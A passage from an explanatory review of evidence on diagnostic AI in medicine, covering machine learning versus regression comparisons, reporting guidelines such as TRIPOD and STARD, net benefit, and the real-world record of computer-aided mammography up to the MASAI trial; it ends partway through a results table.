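| All 28 studies | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| The 8 studies with over 5,000 patients | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| The other 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

All ten of the networks' wins came from the smaller studies, where chance and overfitting have the most effect. A tie among more than 5,000 patients is much stronger evidence of similar accuracy than a tie among 300. Sargent saw some signs of publication bias, which would help explain the pattern if developers were less inclined to publish small studies in which their network lost. However, counting wins doesn't show how large they were, and the large studies may have differed from the small ones in other ways, such as the inputs they recorded. Sargent concluded that neural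 networks should not replace standard statistical methods as the first choice for classifying medical data, but that researchers should keep using both.

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, examined 71 studies from January 2016 to August 2017. Only 19 were purely diagnostic, and 50 were prognostic. Besides neural networks, they included support vector machines, single decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees. They extracted 282 comparisons of AUC between regression and one of these methods, then checked each for five ways in which it could be unfair:

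- a biased or unclear method of validation
- automatic selection of inputs for one model only
- different treatment of continuous measurements, such as age
- different candidate inputs
- correction for a rare outcome in one model only

A comparison with none of these problems counted as being at low risk of bias. To average the differences, the reviewers used the logit of the AUC, which stretches the scale near 1:

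$$\text{logit(AUC)} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}$$

| Comparisons | Average advantage of machine learning in logit(AUC) (95% interval) | What a regression AUC of 0.80 would become |
|---|---|---|
| 145 at low risk of bias | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) |
| 137 at high risk of bias | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.86) |

Machine learning showed an advantage only in the comparisons at high risk of bias. This would be expected if flawed validation inflates the measured performance of flexible models more than that of simple ones. A regression with 19 inputs, the median in these studies, has 20 numbers to fit, while a network with the same inputs and ten hidden units has 211 and can fit many more chance patterns. In 48 of the 71 studies, the validation was unclear or possibly biased, often because the developers had tuned the model or selected its inputs on all the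 data.

Regression also matched machine learning even though most studies did little to refine the regression models. Only seven studies checked whether a measurement had a curved relationship with the outcome, and 63 did not mention whether they had considered combinations of inputs. A statistician would routinely consider both. However, single decision trees, the most common machine learning method, did worse than the others and may have lowered the machine learning average. The confidence interval is also compatible with a small advantage for either regression or machine learning.

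More recent evidence hasn't settled the matter. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) collected results from 30 reviews and studies covering at least 18 categories of disease. Typical AUCs were 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression, 0.83 to 0.87 for gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and 0.84 to 0.88 for neural networks. But the studies differed in their diseases, patients and validation methods, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the model type. The gap is about as large as the one Christodoulou and colleagues found in the biased comparisons. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* also compared methods on the same people, in two large health surveys. A neural network ranked those people about as well as the other methods did, but it performed very badly when its scores were converted into decisions using a threshold.

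Many individual comparisons are too small to add much evidence. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026), a prognostic study of 78 patients who had surgery for bleeding around the brain, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.881 and the best machine learning method 0.885. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more between the best and worst methods, twice the observed difference of 0.015. As its discussion section notes, the result does not prove that the methods are equivalent.

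### Why the ties do not extend to images

Defenders of neural networks can fairly object that these reviews concern tabular data, in which each patient is a row of measurements such as age and blood pressure. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded models that used images, signals, or high-dimensional data such as the activity of thousands of genes. Only three of the 26 neural network studies in their review clearly used more than one hidden layer.

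There are good reasons to expect a different result for images. A logistic regression on raw pixels gives each position in the picture a fixed weight, so it can't recognise the same haemorrhage if it appears a few millimetres to the left. In a table of patient data, a doctor or a laboratory has already identified most of the relevant features, as with the nine grades in the Wisconsin breast cancer data. Christodoulou and colleagues add that machine learning tends to do best where the signal is strong compared with the noise, as in reading handwriting, while clinical prediction is often noisy.

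For images, the fairer comparison is with an older program that uses hand-built features. At a similar sensitivity, Gulshan and colleagues' deep network for detecting retinopathy raised false alarms about a sixth as often as the Iowa Detection Program. The two tests used different photographs and reference standards, so the exact gap means little, but these differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

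Christodoulou and colleagues found 23 comparisons with more than 100 inputs, and these do not support the related claim that machine learning outperforms regression when there are many inputs. The median difference in AUC was −0.005, very slightly in favour of regression, though all 23 comparisons were at high risk of bias and so are weak evidence.

### What a tie would justify

If a network and a regression are equally accurate on the same patients, a hospital should normally choose the regression. Doctors can see how much each input counts, and a statistician can easily adjust the model when local risk differs. The network might still be preferable if it needs fewer or cheaper measurements.

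A program that matched specialists in a fair comparison would be valuable where there are no specialists, because a clinic that would otherwise rely on a general practitioner, or on nobody, could offer its patients something close to a specialist's reading. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, on skin cancer, likewise predicts that programs will be most useful to generalists and to clinicians with less access to specialists. But the program would have to perform as well with that clinic's patients and equipment. A program that equals dermatologists on sharp photographs of suspicious moles in a university hospital may not equal them on a nurse's phone pictures of all kinds of rashes.

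If a program is only about as accurate as specialists, a hospital that already has those specialists would need another reason to use it, such as speed or cost. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that a program with similar accuracy and a shorter reading time might be worth investigating, but only 18 of the 81 studies they reviewed timed both the program and the doctors.

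## Reporting standards and whether papers followed them

Readers can check a study for leakage, unsuitable patients or an unfair comparison only if the paper describes what the researchers did. Many papers omit some of these details. For example, Racz and Csukly could not tell from some schizophrenia articles how the developers had split the data.

A reporting guideline lists the facts that authors should include in a paper, such as how they selected the patients. A risk-of-bias tool lists questions that reviewers answer about a published study to judge whether its design or analysis probably distorted the results. A paper can do well on one and badly on the other. Garcia and colleagues, for example, reported plainly that they had chosen PERFEX's cut-off using their test patients, which is a biased method. Conversely, researchers may enrol every patient with suspected disease for a whole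 year but write only that they "included 400 patients", so readers can't tell that the design was sound.

### The guidelines and tools

From 2003, researchers could follow STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) when reporting diagnostic accuracy studies. According to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, the original had 25 items and a flow diagram showing how many patients were in the study at each stage. *STARD 2015*, by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), revised the list to 30 items and kept a single list for all medical tests, so it applies to neural networks as well as blood tests.

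TRIPOD, published in 2015, covers models that combine several inputs to estimate whether a patient has a disease or will have a later outcome. It followed a series of reviews that had found poor reporting. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* describes one such review, which covered 71 papers from 2008 in six leading general medical journals. For most of the 2000s and 2010s, developers therefore had STARD for reporting diagnostic accuracy but no comparable guideline for reporting how they had built the model.

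| | Diagnostic accuracy studies | Prediction models |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting guidelines for authors | STARD (2003, revised 2015), STARD-AI (2025) | TRIPOD (2015), TRIPOD+AI (2024) |
| Risk-of-bias tools for reviewers | QUADAS-2 (2011) | PROBAST (2019), PROBAST+AI (2025) |

With PROBAST, reviewers answer about 20 questions in four areas: the participants, the predictors (the model's inputs), the outcome (in a diagnostic study, the true diagnosis) and the analysis. They can answer yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or "no information". Reviewers can rate an area at high risk of bias because of a single "no", and they rate the whole study at high risk if any area is.

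In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) applied PROBAST, a tool for assessing risk of bias, to 152 machine learning papers from 2018 and 2019 (58 diagnostic and 94 prognostic), excluding programs that read images. They rated 148 of 171 analyses (87%) at high risk of bias. The problems were mostly statistical, with 84% of the models at high risk for their analysis, compared with 24% for their participants and 9% for their predictors. In 85 of the 152 papers, the developers had too few patients with the outcome for the number of predictors they considered. Because one failing is enough for a high-risk rating, the 87% doesn't measure how far the published accuracy figures were from the truth.

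QUADAS-2 assesses similar things in diagnostic accuracy studies, including patient selection, the reference standard, and whether all patients had the reference test at a suitable time. Its ratings depend heavily on who applies it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine-Learning Models on Predicting Chemo-Brain in Breast Cancer Survivors* used it to rate three studies of programs for detecting problems with memory and thinking after chemotherapy. The reviewers found that none had included patients inappropriately, although the studies had enrolled 114 people with cancer and 119 healthy controls. Other reviewers might well have marked the studies down for spectrum bias.

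### What a reader loses when an item is missing

*Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2022), a second review of the same 152 papers, checked their reporting against TRIPOD. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* (Collins, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) had earlier examined 78 papers from 2010 that tested a model on patients whose data had not been used to develop it. Of these papers, 19 were diagnostic.

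**Patient selection.** Under STARD, authors report whether they enrolled a consecutive series, a random sample or a convenience sample, and how severe the patients' disease was. If a paper leaves this out, readers can't tell whether its sensitivity was measured on obvious cases or on the full range of patients. Andaur Navarro and colleagues had too little information to judge who had been included or excluded for 47 of the 152 models and 12 of the 19 external validations.

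**Missing data.** The chest-pain network of Baxt and colleagues used 40 inputs, and on average 5% of them were missing. If the gaps were scattered at random, the share of patients with a complete record would be

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

or about 280 of the 2,204 patients. Real gaps tend to cluster in the same patients, so the true share was probably higher. Still, developers who drop every incomplete record can lose most of their patients, and the rest may be unusual, for instance because doctors order more tests for people who worry them. Collins and colleagues found no explicit mention of missing data in 42 of their 78 papers. In one of the others, the researchers had no data at all on one of the model's inputs and entered zero for every patient. Only 44 of the 152 machine learning papers fully reported how the developers had handled missing data. Some learning methods can work with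 incomplete records, as Andaur Navarro and colleagues point out, but a reader still needs to know that the developers relied on this.

Authors should describe how they established the true diagnosis, known as the reference standard, and whether the people who decided it knew the program's answer or its inputs. If radiologists see the program's answer first, their agreement with it partly reflects its influence on them. For 79 of the 152 models, Andaur Navarro and colleagues could not tell whether the people who determined the outcome knew the model's inputs.

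**Sample size.** Readers need to know how many patients had the outcome to judge how precise a sensitivity estimate is, but 16 of the 78 external validation papers did not report that number. TRIPOD also includes an item on how the researchers decided the study's size, which 27 of the 152 machine learning papers reported. Without that explanation, readers can't rule out that the researchers stopped adding patients when the results looked good.

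For a logistic regression, the **full model** means all the weights, including the constant $w_0$. Suppose a paper gives every weight except the constant, and a patient's weighted inputs add up to 2. If the constant is −2, the predicted risk is 50%. If it is −4, the risk is 12%. Without the constant, a reader could still rank patients correctly, and so reproduce the AUC, but could not calculate any patient's risk. Collins and colleagues found that developers had simplified 62 of 120 models into points scores, but had published a way to convert points into a risk for only nine of them.

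Of the 152 machine learning papers, 106 reported how well the model separated patients with and without the outcome, but only 19 reported calibration. Of the 78 external validation papers, 53 did not report it. Calibration doesn't apply to programs that return only a yes or no. For the others, a doctor can't tell without it whether the predicted risks are too high, as the Berlin prostate network's were at Bad Saarow.

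Researchers may have followed a good practice without reporting it. Only seven of the 152 papers fully reported whether the people who measured the predictors were unaware of the outcome. The same team nevertheless judged that they were certainly or probably unaware of it for 88 of the models, presumably because reviewers can often work this out. For example, knowing a diagnosis can't affect a patient's recorded age.

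### How much of the checklist papers covered

Among the 152 machine learning papers, the median paper reported 38.7% of the TRIPOD items that applied to it. The median was 35.7% for diagnostic papers and 40.0% for prognostic papers, a difference too small to mean much.

These percentages make the reporting look worse than it was, because reviewers count an item only if the paper supplies every part of it. A title, for instance, should identify the type of study, indicate that it concerns a prediction model, and name the patients and the outcome. About 91% of the titles named the outcome, but only 11% identified the type of study, and fewer than 5% met all four requirements. No abstract met all of its requirements. Omitting the word "development" from a title matters little to a doctor and is much less serious than omitting the model.

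Other reviews give a wide range of figures. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* examined 2019 papers on cancer prognosis. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Assisted Detection of Keratoconus* covered programs that diagnose keratoconus, a disease in which the cornea thins and bulges. *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) looked at the seven general medical journals with the highest impact factors.

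| Papers | Typical share of TRIPOD items reported |
|---|---|
| 35 on machine learning for keratoconus (diagnostic) | 28% |
| 152 on machine learning, all fields, 2018–19 | 39% |
| 62 on machine learning for cancer prognosis, 2019 | 41% |
| 146 on models built without machine learning, 2014 | 44% |
| 81 comparing deep networks with clinicians on images | 62% |
| 38 in seven leading general journals, 2016–17 | 76% |

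The figures for the 146 papers and for the 81 image studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed come from the discussion in Andaur Navarro and colleagues' paper. Different teams scored the studies, so small differences between rows mean little.

Papers on conventional models were reported only slightly better than the machine learning papers, and studies of ordinary medical tests had similar faults. *The quality of reporting of primary test accuracy studies* assessed 300 papers in obstetrics and gynaecology. In both specialties, fewer than half adequately described how they sampled participants or whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test result. The developers of AI programs look less careless by comparison, but readers still lack the information their papers left out.

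### Whether the guidelines changed practice

STARD seems to have helped a little. According to Bossuyt and colleagues, papers published after the 2003 version reported an average of 1.4 more items (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* found that the improvement varied even within cardiac imaging. Adherence rose from 65% to 74% for MRI and from 62% to 79% for CT, but stayed at about 72% for SPECT, the kind of scan that PERFEX interprets.

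Most journals only recommended the checklist, but *Radiology* made it compulsory in 2016. *Has the quality of reporting improved* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) compared the journal's diagnostic accuracy studies from 2015 and 2019, and found that the median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29. The comparison excluded papers on developing models, so it is mostly evidence about imaging tests in general.

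| What the authors reported | 2015 (39 papers) | 2019 (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram of participants | 38% | 96% |
| Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series | 56% | 93% |
| What those applying the reference standard knew | 26% | 37% |
| How they handled missing results | 31% | 22% |
| Intended sample size and how they determined it | 5% | 11% |
| Table of test results against the reference standard | 5% | 11% |

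The flow diagram and the description of the series improved a lot, and both are easy to add when writing up. A sample size calculation is harder because researchers have to do it before the study starts. That can't explain the last row, the two-by-two table, which anyone with the data could produce in minutes. There was no comparison journal, so some of the improvement might have happened without the rule.

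The evidence that TRIPOD improved reporting is weaker. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues compared 32 papers from before the guideline (2012 to 2014) with 38 from after it (2016 and 2017). The earlier papers reported 74% of the guideline's items and the later ones 76%, and papers that cited TRIPOD did no better than those that didn't. Reporting of some important items did improve. The share of papers reporting calibration rose from 66% to 87%, and the share presenting the full model rose from 27% to 42%. But only four of the later papers were diagnostic, compared with 13 of the earlier ones, so the different mix of papers may explain part of the change.

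Two years may also be too short for a guideline to take effect. But of the 89 cancer papers from June and July 2023 that included an external validation, only 57 (64%) assessed calibration, and just one reported a sample size calculation.

Most developers of machine learning programs had apparently not tried to follow TRIPOD. Developers stated that they had in only five of the 152 papers from 2018 and 2019. The papers' low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the guideline works when people use it.

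### Access to the model, the code and the data

Even a very detailed paper may not let others test the program. Outsiders need the finished model to run it on new patients. They also need the code that prepared the data and trained the model, so that they can look for leakage that the text doesn't reveal. With the patient data, they can repeat the analysis and look for problems that the developers missed, as Baggerly and colleagues did with the ovarian cancer spectra.

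A neural network with 421 weights won't fit neatly in a journal table, but its developers can share it as a small file. Developers gave the full model in only 6 (5%) of the 116 machine learning papers to which that reporting item applied. In 31 of the 152 papers, they explained how to obtain a prediction for a new patient, often with a scoring rule or an online calculator.

If the model isn't available, other researchers can try to rebuild it from its published description. Zech and colleagues did this with CheXNet, so strictly speaking their results apply only to the rebuilt network. In other cases, only the developers can run a proper test. Collins and colleagues give the example of FRAX, a prognostic model for fractures caused by weak bones. Many clinical guidelines include it, yet its developers had published too little for independent researchers to evaluate it.

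Models probably look better when their developers do the testing. In the papers from 2010, the average AUC was 0.78 when a model's developers took part in the external test and 0.72 when an independent team ran it. The teams tested different models on different patients, so favouritism may not explain the whole gap. It would be easier to tell how much it explains if outsiders could run all the models.

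Developers have some good reasons not to share everything, since medical records are confidential and a company may not want to give away its product. But confidentiality mainly justifies restricting the data, and developers can let others test a program without releasing the weights, as the Berlin team did by putting ProstataClass online. A web page is a poor substitute for a downloadable file when researchers have to type in thousands of patients by hand, but it is much better than no access. Sharing was still rare in 2023, when four of the 89 cancer papers shared their code.

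### What the AI versions added

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 2015 checklist with one of 27 main items and 52 parts, for both regression and machine learning. Authors should now describe how they divided the data, how they tuned the model's settings, and whether they used any method to balance common and rare outcomes. These details would help readers spot some of the data leaks that inflated earlier results, such as duplicating patients' records before the split. Other new items cover the availability of data and code, and whether the model works equally well for different social groups. Authors can provide the full model as a formula, a file or an online service, and should state any restrictions on its use.

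Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published the equivalent for diagnostic accuracy, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, in September 2025. Its 18 new or modified items cover the datasets, the program and how the researchers evaluated it, and possible bias against particular groups. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that the longer list may discourage authors. They also have many lists to choose from. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues found 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting clinical AI by February 2026, most of them reporting guidelines.

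PROBAST+AI has 34 questions about bias and quality, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. Of these, 16 concern how the developers built the model and 18 concern how researchers evaluated it. Separating them is an improvement, because a network trained on only 60 patients is badly developed, but its accuracy figure may still be trustworthy if an independent team tests it on 2,000 consecutive patients. The part on analysis also covers leakage, as *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* notes.

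### Judging older papers by newer standards

*Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* acknowledges that much of the evidence for diagnostic programs appeared before any reporting guideline specific to AI existed. For this reason, *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* assessed papers on this dangerous complication of pregnancy with the original PROBAST instead of the AI version. The reviewers expected the AI version's results to be "dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias".

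Comparing scores from different checklists can also mislead. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* gives an average adherence of 38% for conventional models and 28% for machine learning models. But the reviewers scored the conventional models against TRIPOD and the machine learning models against the longer TRIPOD+AI, so some of the gap may come from the difference in checklists.

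Papers can fairly be judged on the reporting items that matter most here. Methodologists had published explanations of spectrum bias, calibration and leakage by 2002, and from 2003 STARD was available to anyone reporting a diagnostic test. It would be unfair to mark papers down for omitting a statement on code sharing or patient involvement, because nobody expected one at the time.

If a paper from 2005 doesn't describe the patients or the reference standard, a hospital deciding whether to use the program can't tell whether the accuracy would apply to its own patients, even if the authors did everything expected of them at the time. Reviewers can be fair to the authors by recording the missing item as "no information" instead of assuming the worst, and by asking them for the details where that is still possible.

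## From accuracy to better care

Even an accurate and well-reported program helps patients only if its answers change what doctors do, and change it for the better.

### The steps between an answer and a healthier patient

A program's correct answer improves care only if it arrives before the doctor decides what to do and the doctor pays attention to it. It must also lead to a different decision than the doctor would have made without it, and that decision must be better for the patient.

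Suppose a program correctly flags 100 patients with a disease. The result arrives in time for 90 of them, and doctors read 75 of those results. They had already diagnosed 60 of the 75 patients, so the program changes the treatment of 15, and perhaps 10 of them recover better because of it. Using the program on patients whose disease doctors tend to miss could improve care far more than making it slightly more sensitive.

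How soon a network can give a result depends partly on its inputs. One strength of the chest-pain network of Baxt and colleagues is that it needed only information available at the first assessment. An emergency doctor can't use a network to decide whom to send home if one of its inputs is a laboratory result that takes two days.

Alert fatigue means that people respond to fewer alerts because so many earlier ones were false or unimportant. If only 8% of a program's alerts are correct, a doctor dismisses more than eleven false alerts for each correct one, and may dismiss the correct one too.

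Automation bias is the tendency to trust a program's answer over one's own judgement or other evidence. A doctor may act on a false alarm, or overlook a visible sign of disease because the program did not flag it. If a doctor and a program each detect 80 of 100 cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, they can find about 96 together, but only if the doctor acts on every alarm and keeps searching as carefully as before. If the doctor searches less carefully and catches only half of the 20 cancers the program misses, the total is 90. If the doctor leaves the search to the program, the total is 80, the same number the doctor would find alone.

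The last step can fail through overdiagnosis, the detection of real disease that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the patient's life. The patient goes through worry and treatment without any benefit. Accuracy studies can't reveal overdiagnosis, because a biopsy confirms the disease and the case is counted as a true positive. Researchers have to compare groups of patients over several years to find out how often it happens.

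### Net benefit

Between measuring accuracy and running a trial, researchers can estimate whether acting on a program's answers would do more good than harm. Vickers and Elkin proposed a simple measure for this in 2006, called net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $p$ is the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not below it, accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. Each false positive therefore cancels out $0.10/0.90$, or one ninth, of a true positive.

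In this invented example, two programs each label 1,000 patients "high risk" or "low risk", and 200 of the patients are ill. When a program has only two possible answers, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged, of 200 | 150 | 190 |
| Healthy patients flagged, of 800 | 36 | 288 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Net benefit if one would act at 10% | 0.146 | 0.158 |
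| Net benefit if one would act at 50% | 0.114 | −0.098 |

Program A has the higher AUC, but program B is more useful to a doctor who would act at a 10% risk of illness. Per 1,000 patients, program B finds 40 more ill patients but raises 252 more false alarms. The extra false alarms offset 28 of those 40, so the gain is equivalent to finding 12 more ill patients with no extra false alarms. Both programs are worth using at this threshold, because acting on all 1,000 patients without a program would have a lower net benefit, 0.111. If the treatment were so dangerous that a doctor would act only above a 50% risk, program A would be better, and following program B would be worse than treating nobody. The two programs are equally useful at a threshold of about 14%.

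The same calculation works on real data. *Artificial Neural Networks in Mammography Interpretation and Diagnostic Decision Making* describes a network that Orr used to estimate the risk of breast cancer. Orr divided about 1,300 cases into four groups by the network's output, and the share with cancer rose from 2 of 391 in the lowest group to 139 of 295 in the highest. Suppose a doctor would order a biopsy at a 2% risk. Not doing biopsies in the lowest group would spare 389 people without cancer and miss two cancers. At that threshold, sparing those 389 people is worth as much as finding about eight cancers, which outweighs the two missed. Orr had also trained the network on most of these cases, so the gain for new patients would probably be smaller.

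A doctor can apply a 2% threshold to a network's output only if the output is a reliable estimate of risk. The same review found that calibration had received little attention in work on mammography networks, so nobody could have applied the threshold properly to many of them.

Net benefit is calculated as if the doctor acts on every alarm and every true positive is equally worth finding. It therefore does not account for automation bias or overdiagnosis.

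### How detection software for mammograms spread

Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) went from accuracy tests to use on most American women having screening, and researchers then studied its effects in practice. The radiologist is supposed to read the mammogram without the software first, then look at the marks and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

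The US Food and Drug Administration approved the technology in 1998 after promising tests on collections of mammograms. Warren Burhenne and colleagues published one of the best-known tests in 2000. They collected earlier mammograms of 427 women whose cancers radiologists had later found by screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of the earlier images should have led to a recall, and the software marked the cancer in 89 of those (77%). The researchers estimated the radiologists' original sensitivity at 79% (427 of 542). If the radiologists had acted on all 89 marks, their sensitivity would have been 95%, and they would have found a fifth more cancers.

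That figure is an upper limit, because it assumes radiologists would have picked out the right marks from all the wrong ones. Warren Burhenne and colleagues did check one possible harm and found that 14 radiologists recalled no more women after installing the software than before.

Results were more mixed in tests where radiologists read the software's marks. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports how 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer had appeared between screenings. With the software, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%. They also recalled women without cancer in 24% of readings instead of 17%, and all 19 had a higher recall rate. The software had marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer.

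About a quarter of those 120 women had cancer. In ordinary screening, about 5 in 1,000 do. At that rate, the same changes in sensitivity and recalls would mean about 140 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found.

Other laboratory results were better. The review of mammography networks describes one that estimated whether clusters of tiny calcium deposits were malignant. With its help, ten radiologists improved their sensitivity from 73.5% to 87.4% and their specificity from 31.6% to 41.9%. But this network helped radiologists decide whether to biopsy a cluster that had already been found, which is a different task from finding one.

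*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how computer-aided detection software spread. In 2001, radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, increased its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. In 2015, Medicare was paying about $7 per examination for the software, and many private insurers were paying more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total at over $400 million a year.

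### What happened in seven American clinics

In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of the software in community practice. They linked records of 429,345 screening mammograms, taken at 43 centres in three states between 1998 and 2002, to cancer registries. Seven of the centres began using the software during those years, and all seven used the same product.

| At the seven centres | Before the software | With the software |
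|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The changes in specificity and biopsies were statistically significant, but the changes in sensitivity and cancers found were not. Only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement in sensitivity. Fenton and colleagues calculated that measuring the change in sensitivity well would take about 750,000 mammograms.

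They also estimated that, for each additional cancer detected, the software would lead radiologists to recall about 157 women, 15 of whom would have a biopsy. That is a cancer rate of 0.6% among the extra women recalled. Among all the mammograms in the study, 0.5% came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year. If the estimate is right, the extra women recalled were hardly more likely to have cancer than women picked at random from everyone screened.

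The study angered many radiologists, and Ridley (2007) collected their objections in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Some pointed out that women at the centres without the software were older and had denser breasts, and that radiologists at the centres with it had less experience. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between centres, including the AUCs of 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. It applies much less to the table above, which compares the same seven centres before and after they adopted the software, because their patients and radiologists changed little.

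Another objection was that the radiologists were still learning to use the marks. Fenton replied that the centres had used the software for 18 months on average, that leaving out the first three months made no real difference, and that the effects did not fade with time. A manager at Hologic, which owned the software's maker, told Ridley that virtually none of the conclusions were statistically significant. The change in the number of cancers found was not significant, but the changes in false alarms and biopsies were.

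The radiologist Stephen Feig and Fenton disagreed about the value of finding more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. After the seven centres adopted the software, DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers they found. Feig saw this as a benefit because he believed most DCIS found by mammography will become invasive. Fenton answered that many of these tumours may grow so slowly that they never cause harm, or that ordinary screening would find them later at an early invasive stage. The study followed women for only a year after each mammogram, so it could not show whether finding the extra DCIS was early detection or overdiagnosis.

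### Larger studies and better software

Fenton's team later repeated the study with 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used the software. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity at those 25 centres fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change. The harm was much smaller than the three-point fall in specificity in 2007, but there was still no sign of a benefit.

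Other researchers reached more favourable conclusions. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports a 2008 comparison in which CAD software raised a single radiologist's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) described a British trial of 31,057 women that compared one radiologist using the software with two radiologists without it. According to Yee, in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*, the two approaches performed comparably.

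The British result is consistent with Fenton's because the software had a different role in each country. In Britain, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so a program that frees one of them for other work is useful even if it finds no extra cancers. In the United States, one radiologist usually read each mammogram, so the software didn't free a radiologist and had to find more cancers to be worth its cost.

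Lehman and colleagues tested whether the software did so once radiologists had switched from film to digital mammograms and gained more experience. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009, by 271 radiologists at 66 centres.

| | With the software (95% interval) | Without it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% (83.6 to 86.9) | 87.3% (84.5 to 89.7) |
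| Specificity | 91.6% (91.0 to 92.2) | 91.4% (90.6 to 92.0) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but the study was large enough to rule out more than a small benefit. After adjustment for differences between the women, the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.60 to 1.10. An odds ratio of 1.10, the upper limit, would raise sensitivity from 87.3% to about 88%. The early tests had suggested that it might rise by 16 percentage points.

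Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read mammograms both with and without the software, and their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup. Most of these radiologists used the software for nearly all their mammograms, so the comparison relies on relatively few cancers found without it. They may also have used it more for difficult cases, which the study could not check.

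Automation bias would explain such a fall. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it. In 2007, Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors and a paid adviser to the software's maker, had warned radiologists never to withdraw a suspicion because the software had left the spot unmarked. But a large reading experiment with digital mammograms found that the marks had no effect on radiologists.

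The number of marks is also a reason to expect alert fatigue. At best, the software would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, the radiologist would have to act on the mark for that cancer and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

Lehman and colleagues questioned whether insurers should keep paying for the software. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton went further and argued that society should not invest broadly in a new medical technology until large studies prove that it works in practice. However, software can change before such studies are finished. An editorial published with Fenton's 2007 paper called for larger controlled studies that measured deaths, but predicted that new technology might soon make them out of date. The pace of change is a good reason to start trials early, but it does little to justify Medicare covering the software for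 14 years without them.

### The MASAI trial

By 2020, deep networks for mammography had the same kind of evidence that the older software had in 1998. Anderson and colleagues found five studies in which radiologists read selected mammograms with and without such a network, and the AUC was higher with the network in all five. They found no published prospective study in a screening population.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI program sorted mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

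The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI (95% interval) | Two radiologists without AI (95% interval) |
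|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
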